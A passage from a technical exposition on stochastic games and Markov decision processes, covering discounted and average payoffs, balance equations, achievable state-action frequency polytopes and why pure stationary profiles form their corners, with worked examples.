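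The choice between averaging and discounting can therefore matter if an analyst judges oscillating strategies by their lower limits. But it does not affect the best that a single decision maker can achieve in a problem with finitely many states. Bishop and colleagues cite a theorem of Feinberg that in such problems the optimal value is the same under all four criteria (the upper and lower limits of both means).

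### Strategies that change with the discount factor

The argument for a fixed strategy keeps the strategy constant as δ tends to 1. The example of Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton shows what happens to payoffs when the strategy changes with δ. At each stage, the player leaves the current state with probability ε = (1 − δ)ᶜ. The rewards here are those of the switching example, and play starts in state 1.

At stage 1, the probability of being in state 1 exceeds the probability of being in state 2 by 1. Each further stage multiplies this difference by 1 − 2ε. The discounted difference between the two states' shares is therefore

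D = (1 − δ) · Σₙ δⁿ⁻¹(1 − 2ε)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − 2ε)), with the sum over n = 1, 2, 3, ….

Substituting (1 − δ)ᶜ for ε simplifies this to

D = 1/(1 + 2δ(1 − δ)ᶜ⁻¹).

As δ tends to 1, the term (1 − δ)ᶜ⁻¹ grows without bound if c is below 1, equals 1 if c is 1, and tends to 0 if c is above 1. So D tends to 0, 1/3 or 1, respectively. The discounted shares of states 1 and 2 are (1 + D)/2 and (1 − D)/2, so the share of state 1 tends to 1/2, 2/3 or 1, the limits given earlier. The discounted payoff is 2D.

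| c | Payoff at δ = 0.99 | Payoff at δ = 0.9999 | Limit as δ → 1 | Long-run average for each fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.671 | 0.667 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.961 | 2.000 | 2 | 0 |

The last column is 0 throughout because ρ gives each state weight 1/2 for any fixed switching probability. For c = 1 and c = 2, the player's payoff in the limit is not 0.

Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton explain the critical case c = 1 by measuring time in units of 1/(1 − δ) stages. When δ is close to 1, the first t units account for a fraction 1 − e⁻ᵗ of the total discounted weight. With c = 1, the player switches states about once per unit of time, and the probability of being in the initial state at time t is (1 + e⁻²ᵗ)/2. The average of this probability, weighted by e⁻ᵗ, is 2/3. With c below 1, the player switches so often per unit of time that the initial state has no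 lasting influence.

This dependence on δ is typical of optimal play in two-player zero-sum games. Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton note that such games have nearly optimal stationary strategies in which each action's probability behaves like a constant times a power of 1 − δ. The limiting payoff is still a weighted sum of stage payoffs, but the weights are the limit of ρ_δ as the strategies change with δ. Solan uses a game of Sorin's to show that a stationary equilibrium for one discount factor can leave a player below the min-max value if the players become more patient but keep the same strategies.

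The problem cannot arise in the two-state example, because every action leaves the current state with probability at least 1/10. Under any stationary profile, the discounted share of each state differs from its long-run share by at most 5(1 − δ). This bound is the same for all stationary profiles, so the difference tends to 0 as δ tends to 1, even if the profile changes with δ. No such bound exists in the switching game, because the player can make the probability of leaving a state arbitrarily small.

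### Infinitely many states

The payoff formula relies on exchanging a limit with a sum, which is always possible for a finite sum but can fail for an infinite one. Altman and Shwartz show this with the process described earlier, which always moves from state k to state k + 1. If every stage costs 1, the average cost is 1, but each state's frequency is 0, so the formula gives 0. The shares add up to 1 at any finite N, but they move to ever higher states as N grows, and nothing remains in the limit.

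To prevent weight from escaping in the limit, we can require the expected frequencies to be *tight*, meaning that for every ε > 0, some finite set of state-action pairs has a total expected share of at least 1 − ε for every N. If payoffs never exceed M in absolute value, the pairs outside this set contribute at most εM to the average, and the argument for finite games applies inside it. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the formula holds along every subsequence on which the frequencies converge.

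The formula requires a further condition when payoffs are unbounded. Suppose that at stage 2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., a player visits state k and receives 2ᵏ. At every other stage, the player is in state 0 and receives nothing. The frequencies are tight, since nearly all stages are in state 0, and the formula gives 0. But the average payoff is close to 2 just after each large payoff and falls to about 1 before the next.

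Altman and Shwartz exclude such cases by requiring *uniform integrability*, which means that very large payoffs contribute negligibly to the expected payoff at every stage. Bounded payoffs always satisfy it. Their theorem also assumes that, under every stationary strategy, play reaches a single recurrent set of states in finite expected time. As a converse, they show that if costs lie between two positive constants and the formula holds at every limit point, the frequencies must be tight.

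*Denumerable State Stochastic Games with Limiting Average Payoff* (Borkar and Ghosh, 1993) derives tightness for games with several players from a condition on the transitions. The condition uses a function w that assigns each state a number and grows without bound along the list of states. Whenever w is above some threshold, its expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount at the next stage, whatever the players do. In a queueing game, w could be the length of the queue, and the condition would require long queues to shrink on average.

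This condition and some technical assumptions, such as a limit on the chance of very large jumps in w, keep play from drifting away. Borkar and Ghosh show that every stationary profile then has an invariant distribution and that each player's average payoff is again the stage payoff weighted by the occupation measure. They use this to prove that a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies exists.

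Discounted and average payoffs also agree less reliably when there are infinitely many states. For the process that moves from k to k + 1, Bishop and colleagues set the payoff in state k to the k-th term of any bounded sequence. The only strategy is stationary, but its payoffs oscillate as the sequence does. Even when both limits exist, they can differ if the decision maker re-optimises for each horizon and each discount factor. *Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control* (2020) constructs a one-player problem in which the optimal N-stage average and the optimal discounted payoff converge to different numbers. Earlier theorems cited in the paper rule this out when convergence is uniform over the initial states.

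### Payoffs that depend on the frequencies

The formula also assumes that a given action profile in a given state always pays the same. In a fishery, the value of a day's catch may depend on how heavily the fleets have fished in the past. Joosten and Samuel (2020), in *On Finding Large Sets of Rewards in Two-Player ETP–ESP Games*, study games in which both the stage payoffs and the transition probabilities are continuous functions of the relative frequencies of past play. If these realised frequencies converge to a fixed vector x, player i's average payoff is

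Σ x(s, a) · uᵢ(s, a; x), with the sum over all pairs (s, a),

where uᵢ(s, a; x) is the stage payoff when past frequencies are x. Because x now appears twice in each term, the payoff is no longer linear in x.

Their example has a High and a Low state, and all payoffs in it share a factor that falls from 1 towards 1/3 as the players depart from the most restrained action profile. Leave the transitions aside and suppose that play were always in High. If the players use the restrained profile at a share 1 − y of the stages and the greediest profile at a share y, each player's average is

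(16(1 − y) + 24y) · (1 − y/3).

Pure restraint (y = 0) and pure greed (y = 1) both give a payoff of 16, but y = 1/2 gives 20 · 5/6, or about 16.7. Mixing the two frequencies equally therefore gives a higher payoff than averaging the two payoffs.

In such games, the set of average payoffs from pure strategies with convergent frequencies need not be convex. According to Joosten and Samuel, earlier work on games with frequency-dependent stage payoffs showed that the players can still attain every payoff in its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. But the expected frequency vector ρ no longer determines the payoff. If a coin toss decides between permanent restraint and permanent greed in the example, ρ is the same as for y = 1/2, but each player's average payoff is 16 either way.

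Related models keep the transitions fixed but let a decision maker's utility be a non-linear function f of the frequencies. This allows objectives that a sum of stage payoffs cannot express, such as visiting all states about equally often or imitating someone else's behaviour. One must then choose whether to apply f to the expected or the realised frequencies. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) show in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that the choice makes no difference if f is linear. If f is convex, its value at the expected frequencies is at most its expected value at the realised frequencies, by Jensen's inequality.

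They illustrate the gap with a process that, like the earlier coin game, moves from an initial state to one of two equally likely absorbing states. The decision maker wants to keep f, the sum of the squared state frequencies, small. In the long-run average version, f is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 at the expected frequencies but 1 in any single play. Averaging the frequencies over K independent plays before applying f gives an expected value of 1/2 + 1/(2K).

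Santos and colleagues show that this difference can persist over an infinite horizon, although earlier work had suggested that it fades. They show that for discounted frequencies and strongly convex f, the difference is at least a constant times the variance of the realised frequencies, divided by K. The difference disappears for a stationary strategy with a single irreducible set if f is continuous and depends on long-run average frequencies, because the realised frequencies then converge to ρ in almost every play.

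Gemp and colleagues recently extended such utilities to games with several players by introducing *convex Markov games*. In these games, each player's utility is a concave function of the discounted frequencies of states and that player's own actions, and it may also depend on the other players' strategies. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) studies games between two players with opposed interests. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) gives a new proof that Nash equilibria exist and proposes a broader model, in which a player's utility may also depend directly on the frequencies of the other players' actions.

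The set of achievable payoffs need not be convex, even when every utility is concave. Suppose that in the switching example the player's utility is θ, the long-run share of stages in state 1, and that an onlooker who takes no action has utility 1 − θ². The player can achieve any θ between 0 and 1 by choosing state 1 with probability θ at every stage. The achievable utility pairs (θ, 1 − θ²) form a curve that contains (0, 1) and (1, 0) but not their midpoint (1/2, 1/2). Spending half the time in each state gives (1/2, 3/4), which is better than the midpoint for the onlooker and the same for the player. When all utilities are concave in the whole frequency vector, mixing two vectors gives each player at least the corresponding mixture of utilities, and possibly more.

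## Which frequency vectors can the players bring about?

Many probability distributions over state-action pairs are not the frequency vector of any play. In the two-state example, the transition probabilities rule out (0, 0, 0, 1), which would require play to be in state 2, with player 2 choosing R, at almost every stage. In general, a set of linear equations determines which vectors the players can achieve.

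### The players as one controller

Players who coordinate fully can use any correlated strategy, so they choose action profiles as a single decision maker would. The states and the transition function q then form a Markov decision process with action profiles as actions, and every theorem about the frequencies in this process also holds for the game's correlated strategies. Solan applies such theorems to games with any number of players. The achievable frequencies depend only on the transitions and the initial state, so the players' incentives do not matter yet.

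### The balance equations

Take any correlated strategy that has a frequency vector ρ. The probability of being in state s′ at stage n + 1 is

Pr(sₙ₊₁ = s′) = Σ Pr(sₙ = s, aₙ = a) · q(s′ | s, a), with the sum over all pairs (s, a).

Now average both sides over n = 1, …, N and let N grow. The right side tends to the sum of ρ(s, a) · q(s′ | s, a). The left side becomes the average probability of s′ over stages 2 to N + 1. This differs from the average over stages 1 to N by at most 1/N, so it tends to ρ(s′). Therefore

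Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = Σ ρ(s, a) · q(s′ | s, a) for every state s′.

These are the *balance equations*. The left side is the share of stages spent in s′, and the right side is the share of stages followed by a stage in s′. Subtracting the share of stages at which play stays in s′ from both sides shows that play enters each state as often as it leaves. The same argument applies to limit points when the frequencies do not converge.

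Let X be the set of all vectors x with non-negative entries that add up to 1 and satisfy the balance equations. X is a *polytope*, a bounded set defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities. One balance equation is always redundant, because each side sums to 1 over all states.

The equations describe X much more briefly than a list of strategies could, as Colaço Carr and colleagues point out for a single decision maker. With ten states and four action profiles in each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 pure stationary profiles, but the description of X has only 40 unknowns and 11 equations.

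In the two-state example, the balance equation for state 1 is

x(1L) + x(1R) = 0.1x(1L) + 0.9x(1R) + 0.9x(2L) + 0.1x(2R),

which simplifies to

0.9x(1L) + 0.1x(1R) = 0.9x(2L) + 0.1x(2R).

The left side is now the frequency of moves from state 1 to state 2, and the right side is the frequency of moves back. The vector (0, 0, 0, 1) violates the equation because it gives 0 on the left and 0.1 on the right. The equation for state 2 is the same, so the four unknowns satisfy two independent equations, this one and the condition that they add up to 1. X is therefore two-dimensional.

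To draw it, let z be the share of state 1 and w the total frequency of R. The balance equation is equivalent to x(1R) − x(2R) = (9/4)(z − 1/2), so z and w together determine all four entries. Plotted with z on the horizontal axis and w on the vertical axis, X is a kite with these corners:

| Corner | Share of state 1 (z) | Frequency of R (w) |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1/2 | 0 |
| LR | 1/10 | 9/10 |
| RR | 1/2 | 1 |
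| RL | 9/10 | 9/10 |

The corners of the kite are the frequency vectors of the four pure stationary profiles. Along each side, one of the four state-action pairs has frequency 0. For example, player 1 never chooses R on the side between LL and LR.

### From a vector back to a strategy

Given a vector x in X, write x(s) for the sum of x(s, a) over all action profiles a. The natural candidate for a strategy with this vector is the stationary correlated strategy that plays a in state s with probability

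x(a | s) = x(s, a)/x(s) if x(s) > 0,

and plays anything in states where x(s) = 0. Substituting x(s) · x(a | s) for x(s, a) in the balance equations gives x(s′) = Σₛ x(s) · P(s, s′), where P is the transition matrix under this strategy. So the numbers x(s) form an invariant distribution.

In a unichain game, there is only one invariant distribution, so the long-run shares of the states must equal it, and the strategy has frequency vector x from every initial state. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2013) traces this result to a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman. Altman and Shwartz extend it to countably many states when play under every stationary strategy reaches a single recurrent set in finite expected time. Stationary strategies then achieve every limiting frequency vector whose entries sum to 1.

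For example, the earlier mixture of LR and RR in the two-state example has ρ = (1/28, 9/28, 0, 18/28) and gives the players payoffs of 55/28 and 1. Play is in state 1 at 10/28 of all stages, and player 1 chooses L at 1/28 of all stages, so in the recovered strategy player 1 chooses L with probability 1/10. Player 2 always chooses R. As a check, play leaves state 1 with probability 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18 and leaves state 2 with probability 0.1, so the share of state 1 is 0.1/0.28 = 10/28.

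When several players act in the same state, the recovered strategy may require them to correlate their actions. In the one-state game where two players each choose between A and B, the balance equation is trivial, so X is the three-dimensional set of all distributions over the four action profiles. Players who randomise independently choose only their two probabilities of A, so their stationary profiles cover only a two-dimensional surface inside X. They can still reach points off this surface, for example by alternating between (A, A) and (B, B), which gives each frequency 1/2.

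If the game is not unichain, the recovery may fail for some initial states. Suppose the target in the switching example is to stay in state 1 all the time, but play starts in state 2. Since x(2) = 0, the formula allows any action in state 2. If the player chooses to stay there, play never reaches state 1.

Kallenberg gives a procedure that avoids this problem when every state can reach every other. It starts with the set of states where x(s) is positive. It then finds a state outside the set with an action that leads into the set with positive probability, assigns that action to the state, and adds the state to the set. It repeats this step until the set contains every state. Play then reaches the original set from any initial state. This gives the right frequencies if the original set is irreducible under the recovered strategy. If the original set splits into several irreducible sets, play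 stays in whichever it reaches first, and the frequencies may be wrong.

### When the states communicate

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that every achievable vector lies in X, whatever the transitions. They prove the converse, that every vector in X is achievable from every initial state, assuming that all states form one communicating set, except for some that are transient under every strategy. This is weaker than the unichain assumption and easier to verify. Kallenberg notes that checking whether a decision process is communicating is computationally easy, while checking whether it is unichain is NP-complete.

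A stationary strategy can achieve any vector x in the interior of X, meaning any x that gives positive frequency to every action profile in every state of the communicating set. The strategy recovered from x then plays every action profile with positive probability. Since some choice of actions leads from each state to every other, play under this strategy also does so with positive probability. The states therefore form a single irreducible set, and the strategy has frequency vector x from every initial state.

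Stationary strategies may fail to bring about frequency vectors on the boundary of X, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis show with the switching game. The state-action pairs in this game are, in order, (stay in 1, leave 1, stay in 2, leave 2). The balance equation requires the frequency of leaving state 1 to equal that of leaving state 2, so X is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2).

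The vector (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), which corresponds to staying in each state half the time, lies in the middle of one side. No stationary strategy achieves it from a fixed initial state. If the strategy leaves both states with positive probability, the actions that leave have positive frequency, but the vector gives them frequency zero. If it leaves only one state with positive probability, play eventually stays in the other forever. If it leaves neither, play stays in the initial state.

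Two strategies described earlier achieve this vector. The player can toss a coin at the first stage to decide where to stay forever, or alternate between the states in blocks of 1, 2, 3, ... stages. Only the second strategy also makes the realised frequencies converge to the vector. After 10,000 stages, the player has changed state about 140 times, so the player leaves a state in only 1.4 per cent of stages, and this share keeps falling.

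A stationary strategy can come arbitrarily close to the frequency vector (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). For example, if the player leaves each state with probability 1/100, the vector is (0.495, 0.005, 0.495, 0.005). When the states communicate, stationary strategies can approximate every boundary point in this way, because there are interior points arbitrarily close to it. Players who accept a small error in their payoffs therefore never need more than a stationary correlated strategy.

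To achieve a boundary point exactly, Mannor and Tsitsiklis generalise the blocks. The recovered strategy may have several irreducible sets, each with a total weight under x. In round k, the players follow this strategy for about 2k stages, divided among the sets in proportion to their weights. They travel from one set to the next by the fastest route. The first N stages contain at most √N complete rounds, and the expected travel time per round is bounded, so the share of time spent travelling tends to 0.

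### How far realised frequencies can stray

The balance equations concern expected frequencies, but a similar result holds for a single play of the game. Let d_N be the distance between X and the realised frequency vector after N stages. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that

Pr(d_N ≥ ε) ≤ C · e^(−cε²N) for every ε > 0 and every N,

where the positive constants C and c depend on the game but not on the strategy. They state the bound for the frequencies of triples consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Adding up over the next state gives the bound for X, with different constants. The bound does not require the states to communicate.

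The proof starts from the fact that, over N stages, the number of times play enters a state always differs from the number of times it leaves by at most one, so the frequencies of entering and leaving differ by at most 1/N. A larger violation of the balance equations can arise only if the transitions are unusual, for instance if play moves from s to s′ after action profile a much more often than q(s′ | s, a) predicts. The players cannot arrange this, because they choose their actions before the next state is drawn. For each triple (s, a, s′), the probability that the actual and predicted numbers of such moves differ by at least ηN after N stages is at most 2e^(−2η²N). A geometric lemma then bounds the frequency vector's distance from X by a constant times the largest violation of the equations that define X.

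In the two-state example, the long-run share of state 2 is at most 9/10. Play can spend at least 95 per cent of the first N stages there only if it leaves state 2 much less often than once in ten stages. Whatever the players do, the probability of this is below 2 per cent for N = 1,000 and below 10⁻¹⁸ for N = 10,000, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent random variables.

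The exponential bound implies that d_N tends to 0 with probability one, even under strategies whose frequencies never converge. In Neyman's example with factorial blocks, the realised frequencies keep swinging between points close to X. A statement about expected frequencies alone would be weaker, because individual plays could still end up far outside X while their average lies inside. The bound also limits what players can gain in a long finite game by adapting to the history, since their chance of exceeding the best long-run average payoff by a fixed amount falls exponentially with the length of the game.

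Conversely, when the states communicate, the strategy with growing blocks makes the realised frequencies converge to its target with probability one. The probability that they are at least ε away from the target falls exponentially, but the constants in the bound depend on the target. *Fast convergence to state-action frequency polytopes for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) uses unichain strategies to bound the speed of convergence uniformly over all limit points.

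### When play can be trapped

If the states do not communicate, X may contain vectors that the players cannot achieve. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of two absorbing states, H and T, where the players have no choices. The balance equations are x(H) = x(H) and x(T) = x(T), which always hold, so X contains every vector (θ, 1 − θ). But if play starts in H, the only achievable vector is (1, 0). X includes the other vectors because the balance equations only require play to enter and leave each state equally often, and do not depend on where it starts.

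Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg solved this problem with a larger linear system. Let b(s) be the probability that play starts in s, so that b(s₁) = 1 if the initial state is fixed. A vector x is achievable if and only if there is a second vector y, also with one entry for each pair (s, a), such that

- **balance:** Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σ x(s, a) · q(s′ | s, a) for every state s′;
- **transfer:** Σₐ x(s′, a) + Σₐ y(s′, a) = b(s′) + Σ y(s, a) · q(s′ | s, a) for every state s′;
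- **signs:** x(s, a) ≥ 0 and y(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The sums without a subscript run over all pairs (s, a). In 1968, Eric Denardo and Bennett Fox used these equations in a linear program. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, proves that the equations describe exactly the achievable vectors, and adds that Arthur Veinott already knew the result in 1973.

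The balance equation is the same as before. For the transfer equation, let T be a stage chosen at random from the first N. Let x(s, a) be the probability that the players play a in s at stage T, and let y(s, a) be the expected number of times they do so before stage T. Both sides of the transfer equation then equal the expected number of visits to s′ up to and including stage T. The left side splits these into visits at stage T and visits before it, and the right side into a visit at the start of play and arrivals from the previous stage.

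The transfer equation therefore holds exactly for every N. The entries of y may grow with N, but the set of vectors x that have a suitable y is closed, so it also contains the limiting frequency vector.

In a state s that play eventually leaves for good, x(s) is 0, and y(s, a) can be the expected number of times the players play a there. In other states, y adjusts for the difference between the initial distribution and the long-run shares. Adding the transfer equations over all states cancels the y terms and shows that the entries of x add up to 1, so this condition doesn't need a separate equation. For the absorbing states H and T, the transfer equation gives x(H) = b(H), as it should.

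### An example with three states

An example from Kallenberg shows how the system works and why stationary strategies are no longer enough. From state 1, the decision maker can move to state 2 or 3. State 2 is absorbing. In state 3, they can stay or move to state 2. Play starts in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 4/16, 3/16 and 9/16.

The balance equations require only that state 1 and the move from 3 to 2 have frequency 0, so they allow any division of the long run between staying in state 2 and staying in state 3. Write y(1→2) for the entry of y for moving from state 1 to state 2, and similarly for the other moves. The transfer equation for state 2 is then

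x(2) = 3/16 + y(1→2) + y(3→2).

The expected share of state 2 is therefore at least 3/16, the probability of starting there. The players can achieve every share from 3/16 to 1, but not always with a stationary strategy.

| Expected long-run share of state 2 | Strategy |
|---|---|
| below 3/16 | none |
| 3/16 to 7/16 | stationary: always stay in state 3, and randomise in state 1 |
| between 7/16 and 1 | not stationary: leave state 3 with some probability at stage 1 only |
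| 1 | stationary: always leave state 3 |

Stationary strategies cannot achieve a share of state 2 between 7/16 and 1, because any positive probability of leaving state 3 at every stage eventually brings play to state 2. The decision maker can achieve a share of 1/2 by always moving from state 1 to state 2, leaving state 3 with probability 1/9 at the first stage, and never leaving it afterwards. The share of state 2 is then 3/16 + 4/16 + (1/9)(9/16) = 1/2.

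The same approach works for every solution (x, y) of the system. Let y(s) be the sum of y(s, a) over all action profiles a. The players begin with a preliminary phase. Each time they arrive in a state s, they end this phase with probability x(s)/(x(s) + y(s)), and otherwise they play a with probability y(s, a)/y(s). The transfer equations imply that play is in state s with probability x(s) when the phase ends. From then on, the players use the recovered probabilities x(a | s). Since the numbers x(s) form an invariant distribution of the recovered strategy, the frequency vector is x.

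In the three-state example, a share of 1/2 corresponds to y(1→2) = 4/16 and y(3→2) = 1/16. A player who starts in state 3 therefore ends the preliminary phase immediately with probability (8/16)/(9/16) = 8/9 and moves to state 2 with probability 1/9, as before. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* constructs a strategy of this form for any achievable target, in which the player switches from one stationary strategy to another at a random time.

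Turning a solution into a single stationary strategy is less reliable. Kallenberg tries the probabilities x(s, a)/x(s) where x(s) is positive and y(s, a)/y(s) elsewhere. Suppose the target share of state 2 in the three-state example is 1/4. One solution has y(1→3) = 4/16 and y(3→2) = 1/16. The resulting strategy always moves from state 1 to state 3 and stays there, so the share of state 2 is only 3/16. Another solution with the same x has y(1→2) = 1/16 and y(1→3) = 3/16. Its strategy moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 1/4 and achieves the target share.

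Such complications matter when the players must meet constraints on their long-run payoffs. For example, requiring each player to receive at least the min-max value is a linear constraint on x that can be added to the system. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* concludes that when there are several irreducible sets, the best strategy under linear constraints is in general randomised and not stationary. According to *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020), methods for solving such problems often rely on strong assumptions about the transitions to ensure that optimal solutions of the equations correspond one-to-one to optimal strategies.

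### Why discounting avoids these difficulties

With discounting, a single set of equations is enough. Separating the first stage from the rest in the definition of ρ_δ gives

Σₐ ρ_δ(s′, a) = (1 − δ) · b(s′) + δ · Σ ρ_δ(s, a) · q(s′ | s, a) for every state s′.

The equations for discounted frequencies include the initial distribution. For any stationary strategy, they have exactly one solution, even if there are several irreducible sets, because the matrix I − δP is always invertible. The stationary strategy recovered from a target frequency vector therefore always achieves that vector from the given initial distribution. For a single decision maker, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the resulting set as one polytope that contains the discounted frequencies of all strategies, with those of pure stationary strategies at its corners.

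As δ tends to 1, the term with b(s′) vanishes and only the balance equations remain. Stationary strategies that change with δ can approach vectors that no fixed stationary strategy achieves. If the player in the switching example leaves the current state with probability √(1 − δ), the discounted share of each state tends to 1/2, as shown earlier, and the frequency of leaving tends to 0. The frequency vector therefore tends to the boundary point (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0).

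## Why is the achievable set convex, with pure stationary profiles at its corners?

In the two-state example, the achievable frequency vectors form a kite whose corners are the frequency vectors of the four pure stationary profiles. The same description by corners holds for every finite stochastic game, even if play can be trapped. Solan states that, for a fixed initial state, the frequency vectors of all correlated strategies form the convex hull of the frequency vectors of the pure stationary profiles.

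With |S| states and |A| action profiles, there are at most |A|^|S| pure stationary profiles, so the hull, which consists of all weighted averages of their frequency vectors, is a polytope. A correlated strategy can use the whole history and coordinate the players' actions in any way, but its frequencies are still a weighted average of those of pure stationary profiles, in which each player's action is determined by the current state alone. These profiles need no correlation because the players don't randomise.

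Every corner of the hull is the vector of some pure stationary profile, but not every such profile gives a corner. In the earlier example with three states and a random start, the pure stationary strategies gave state 2 a share of 3/16, 7/16 or 1. The strategy with share 7/16 moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays in state 3. Its vector lies between the other two, so it is not a corner.

A pure stationary profile gives a corner if play is certain to end up in one particular irreducible set. Suppose its vector ρ is an average of two achievable vectors. Both must have frequency 0 wherever ρ does, so they use only the profile's actions in that irreducible set. Both also satisfy the balance equations, and the set has only one invariant distribution, so both equal ρ. Therefore, every pure stationary profile in a unichain game gives a corner.

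### Where the theorem comes from

Altman and Shwartz credit the result for finite one-player problems to Cyrus Derman, to Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg, and to an earlier paper of their own. Derman gave conditions under which stationary strategies achieve every achievable vector. Hordijk and Kallenberg's larger linear system, described earlier, covers all finite problems, including those where stationary strategies can't achieve every such vector. In 1991, Altman and Shwartz extended the result to countably many states, showing that under regularity conditions the set of frequencies is still compact and convex, with pure stationary strategies at its extreme points.

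Solan cites three later papers for a weaker statement, in which the hull is taken over all stationary correlated strategies, including randomised ones. One is by Eitan Altman and Vladimir Gaitsgory (1993). Another, *Approximating a sequence of observations by a simple process* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2004), studies long sequences of states from a process whose transition probabilities must lie in given polyhedra. In a game, these would be the transition probabilities that the players can produce by mixing action profiles. The paper shows that a process with at most |S| phases, each with fixed transition probabilities, can typically reproduce the observed state frequencies closely. The overall frequencies are then roughly the average of the frequencies in each phase, weighted by the phase's length.

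Rosenberg and colleagues assume that some permitted choice of transitions makes all the states one irreducible set. They explain why with an example like the earlier coin game, where no permitted process can reliably reproduce an observed sequence that ends in one of the two absorbing states. Their approximation therefore does not cover games with irreversible moves, although the convex-hull theorem does.

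In the third paper, Mannor and Tsitsiklis take the full theorem, with pure stationary strategies, from Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes. They use it to prove that every achievable vector satisfies the balance equations. The vectors of pure stationary strategies satisfy these equations, and because the equations are linear, all weighted averages of those vectors satisfy them too.

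### Convexity from an initial lottery

Let τ and τ′ be correlated strategies with frequency vectors ρ and ρ′. Before stage 1, the players hold a lottery that selects τ with probability β and τ′ with probability 1 − β, and then follow the selected strategy forever. For every N, the expected share of each state-action pair in the first N stages is β times its share under τ plus (1 − β) times its share under τ′. Taking limits gives the frequency vector βρ + (1 − β)ρ′.

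A correlated strategy draws its action profile after each public history, which does not include the result of the lottery. But the players can do without the lottery. After a history h, let w(h) be the probability that the lottery selected τ, given h. By Bayes' rule,

w(h) = β · Pr(h under τ) / [β · Pr(h under τ) + (1 − β) · Pr(h under τ′)].

The correlated strategy that plays a after h with probability

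w(h) · τ(a | h) + (1 − w(h)) · τ′(a | h)

gives every course of play the same probability as the lottery does. It therefore has the same frequency vector, and the achievable set is convex. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, cite a more general version of this fact, for lotteries over any number of strategies.

In the switching example, suppose play starts in state 1 and the lottery chooses with equal odds between always going to state 1 and always going to state 2. At stage 1, w(h) is 1/2, so the player picks an action at random. That action reveals the result of the lottery, so w(h) is 0 or 1 from then on. This is the earlier strategy of tossing a coin at the first stage to decide where to stay forever.

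### Why nothing lies outside the hull

Every vector in the convex hull of the pure stationary vectors is achievable, because the players can choose a pure stationary profile by lottery. To prove that no other vector is achievable, we treat the players as a single decision maker and give each state-action pair an arbitrary reward c(s, a), which need not be any player's payoff.

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that some pure stationary strategy is optimal for every discount factor δ close enough to 1, whatever the initial state. For each δ, at least one pure stationary strategy is optimal. The discounted payoff of each such strategy is a ratio of two polynomials in δ, so the payoffs of any two are equal either for all δ or for only finitely many. Since there are finitely many pure stationary strategies, their ranking stops changing once δ is close enough to 1, and a strategy that is optimal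 at that point remains optimal as δ approaches 1.

Let f be this strategy, with frequency vector ρ_f, and let τ be any correlated strategy with a frequency vector ρ. For δ close to 1, f has at least as high a discounted payoff as τ. As δ tends to 1, both payoffs converge to their long-run averages, so

Σ ρ_f(s, a) · c(s, a) ≥ Σ ρ(s, a) · c(s, a), with the sums over all pairs (s, a).

Suppose that some achievable vector ρ lies outside the hull. Because the hull is closed and convex, the separating hyperplane theorem lets us choose numbers c(s, a) so that the sum of c(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all state-action pairs is larger than the corresponding sum for every vector in the hull. With these numbers as rewards, a strategy that achieves ρ would earn more than every pure stationary strategy, which contradicts the inequality. So every achievable vector lies in the hull.

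In the two-state example, with entries in the order (1L, 1R, 2L, 2R), the rewards (0.9, 0.1, −0.9, −0.1) separate the vector (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) from the hull. Each reward is the probability of moving to the other state, with a minus sign for moves from state 2 to state 1. Moves in the two directions balance in the long run, so all four pure stationary profiles have an average reward of 0. The vector (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) would give 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4, so no strategy achieves it.

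Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a separating hyperplane to show that the achievable set is the same from every initial state if all states communicate, apart from some that are transient under every strategy. Suppose a vector were achievable from one initial state but not from another. Some choice of rewards would then give a higher optimal average from the first state than from the second. This is impossible because, under the same condition, the optimal average reward doesn't depend on the initial state.

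### Removing randomisation one state at a time

The separating hyperplane argument shows that suitable weights exist but does not construct them. Solan finds weights by induction on the number of states in which a stationary correlated strategy randomises. At each step, he writes the strategy's frequency vector as a weighted average of the vectors of strategies that randomise in one fewer state. After at most |S| steps, only pure stationary profiles remain.

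Let τ be a stationary correlated strategy that randomises in state s. For each action profile a that τ may play there, let τ[a] be the strategy that always plays a in s and agrees with τ in all other states. Let ρ and ρ[a] be the frequency vectors of τ and τ[a].

Suppose for now that play starts in s and is certain to return to s whichever action profile the players choose there. We can then divide play into cycles, each of which begins with a visit to s and ends just before the next visit. Under τ, a cycle begins with a with probability τ(a | s) and then continues exactly as it would under τ[a]. Let e(a) be the expected length of a cycle that begins with a, and let k(a) be the vector of expected numbers of times each state-action pair occurs in it. Long-run frequencies equal expected counts per cycle divided by the expected length of a cycle, so

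ρ[a] = k(a)/e(a) and ρ = Σ τ(a | s) · k(a) / Σ τ(a | s) · e(a), with the sums over a.

Replacing k(a) by e(a) · ρ[a] in the second equation gives ρ = Σ w(a) · ρ[a], with weights

w(a) = τ(a | s) · e(a) / Σ τ(b | s) · e(b), with the sum over all action profiles b.

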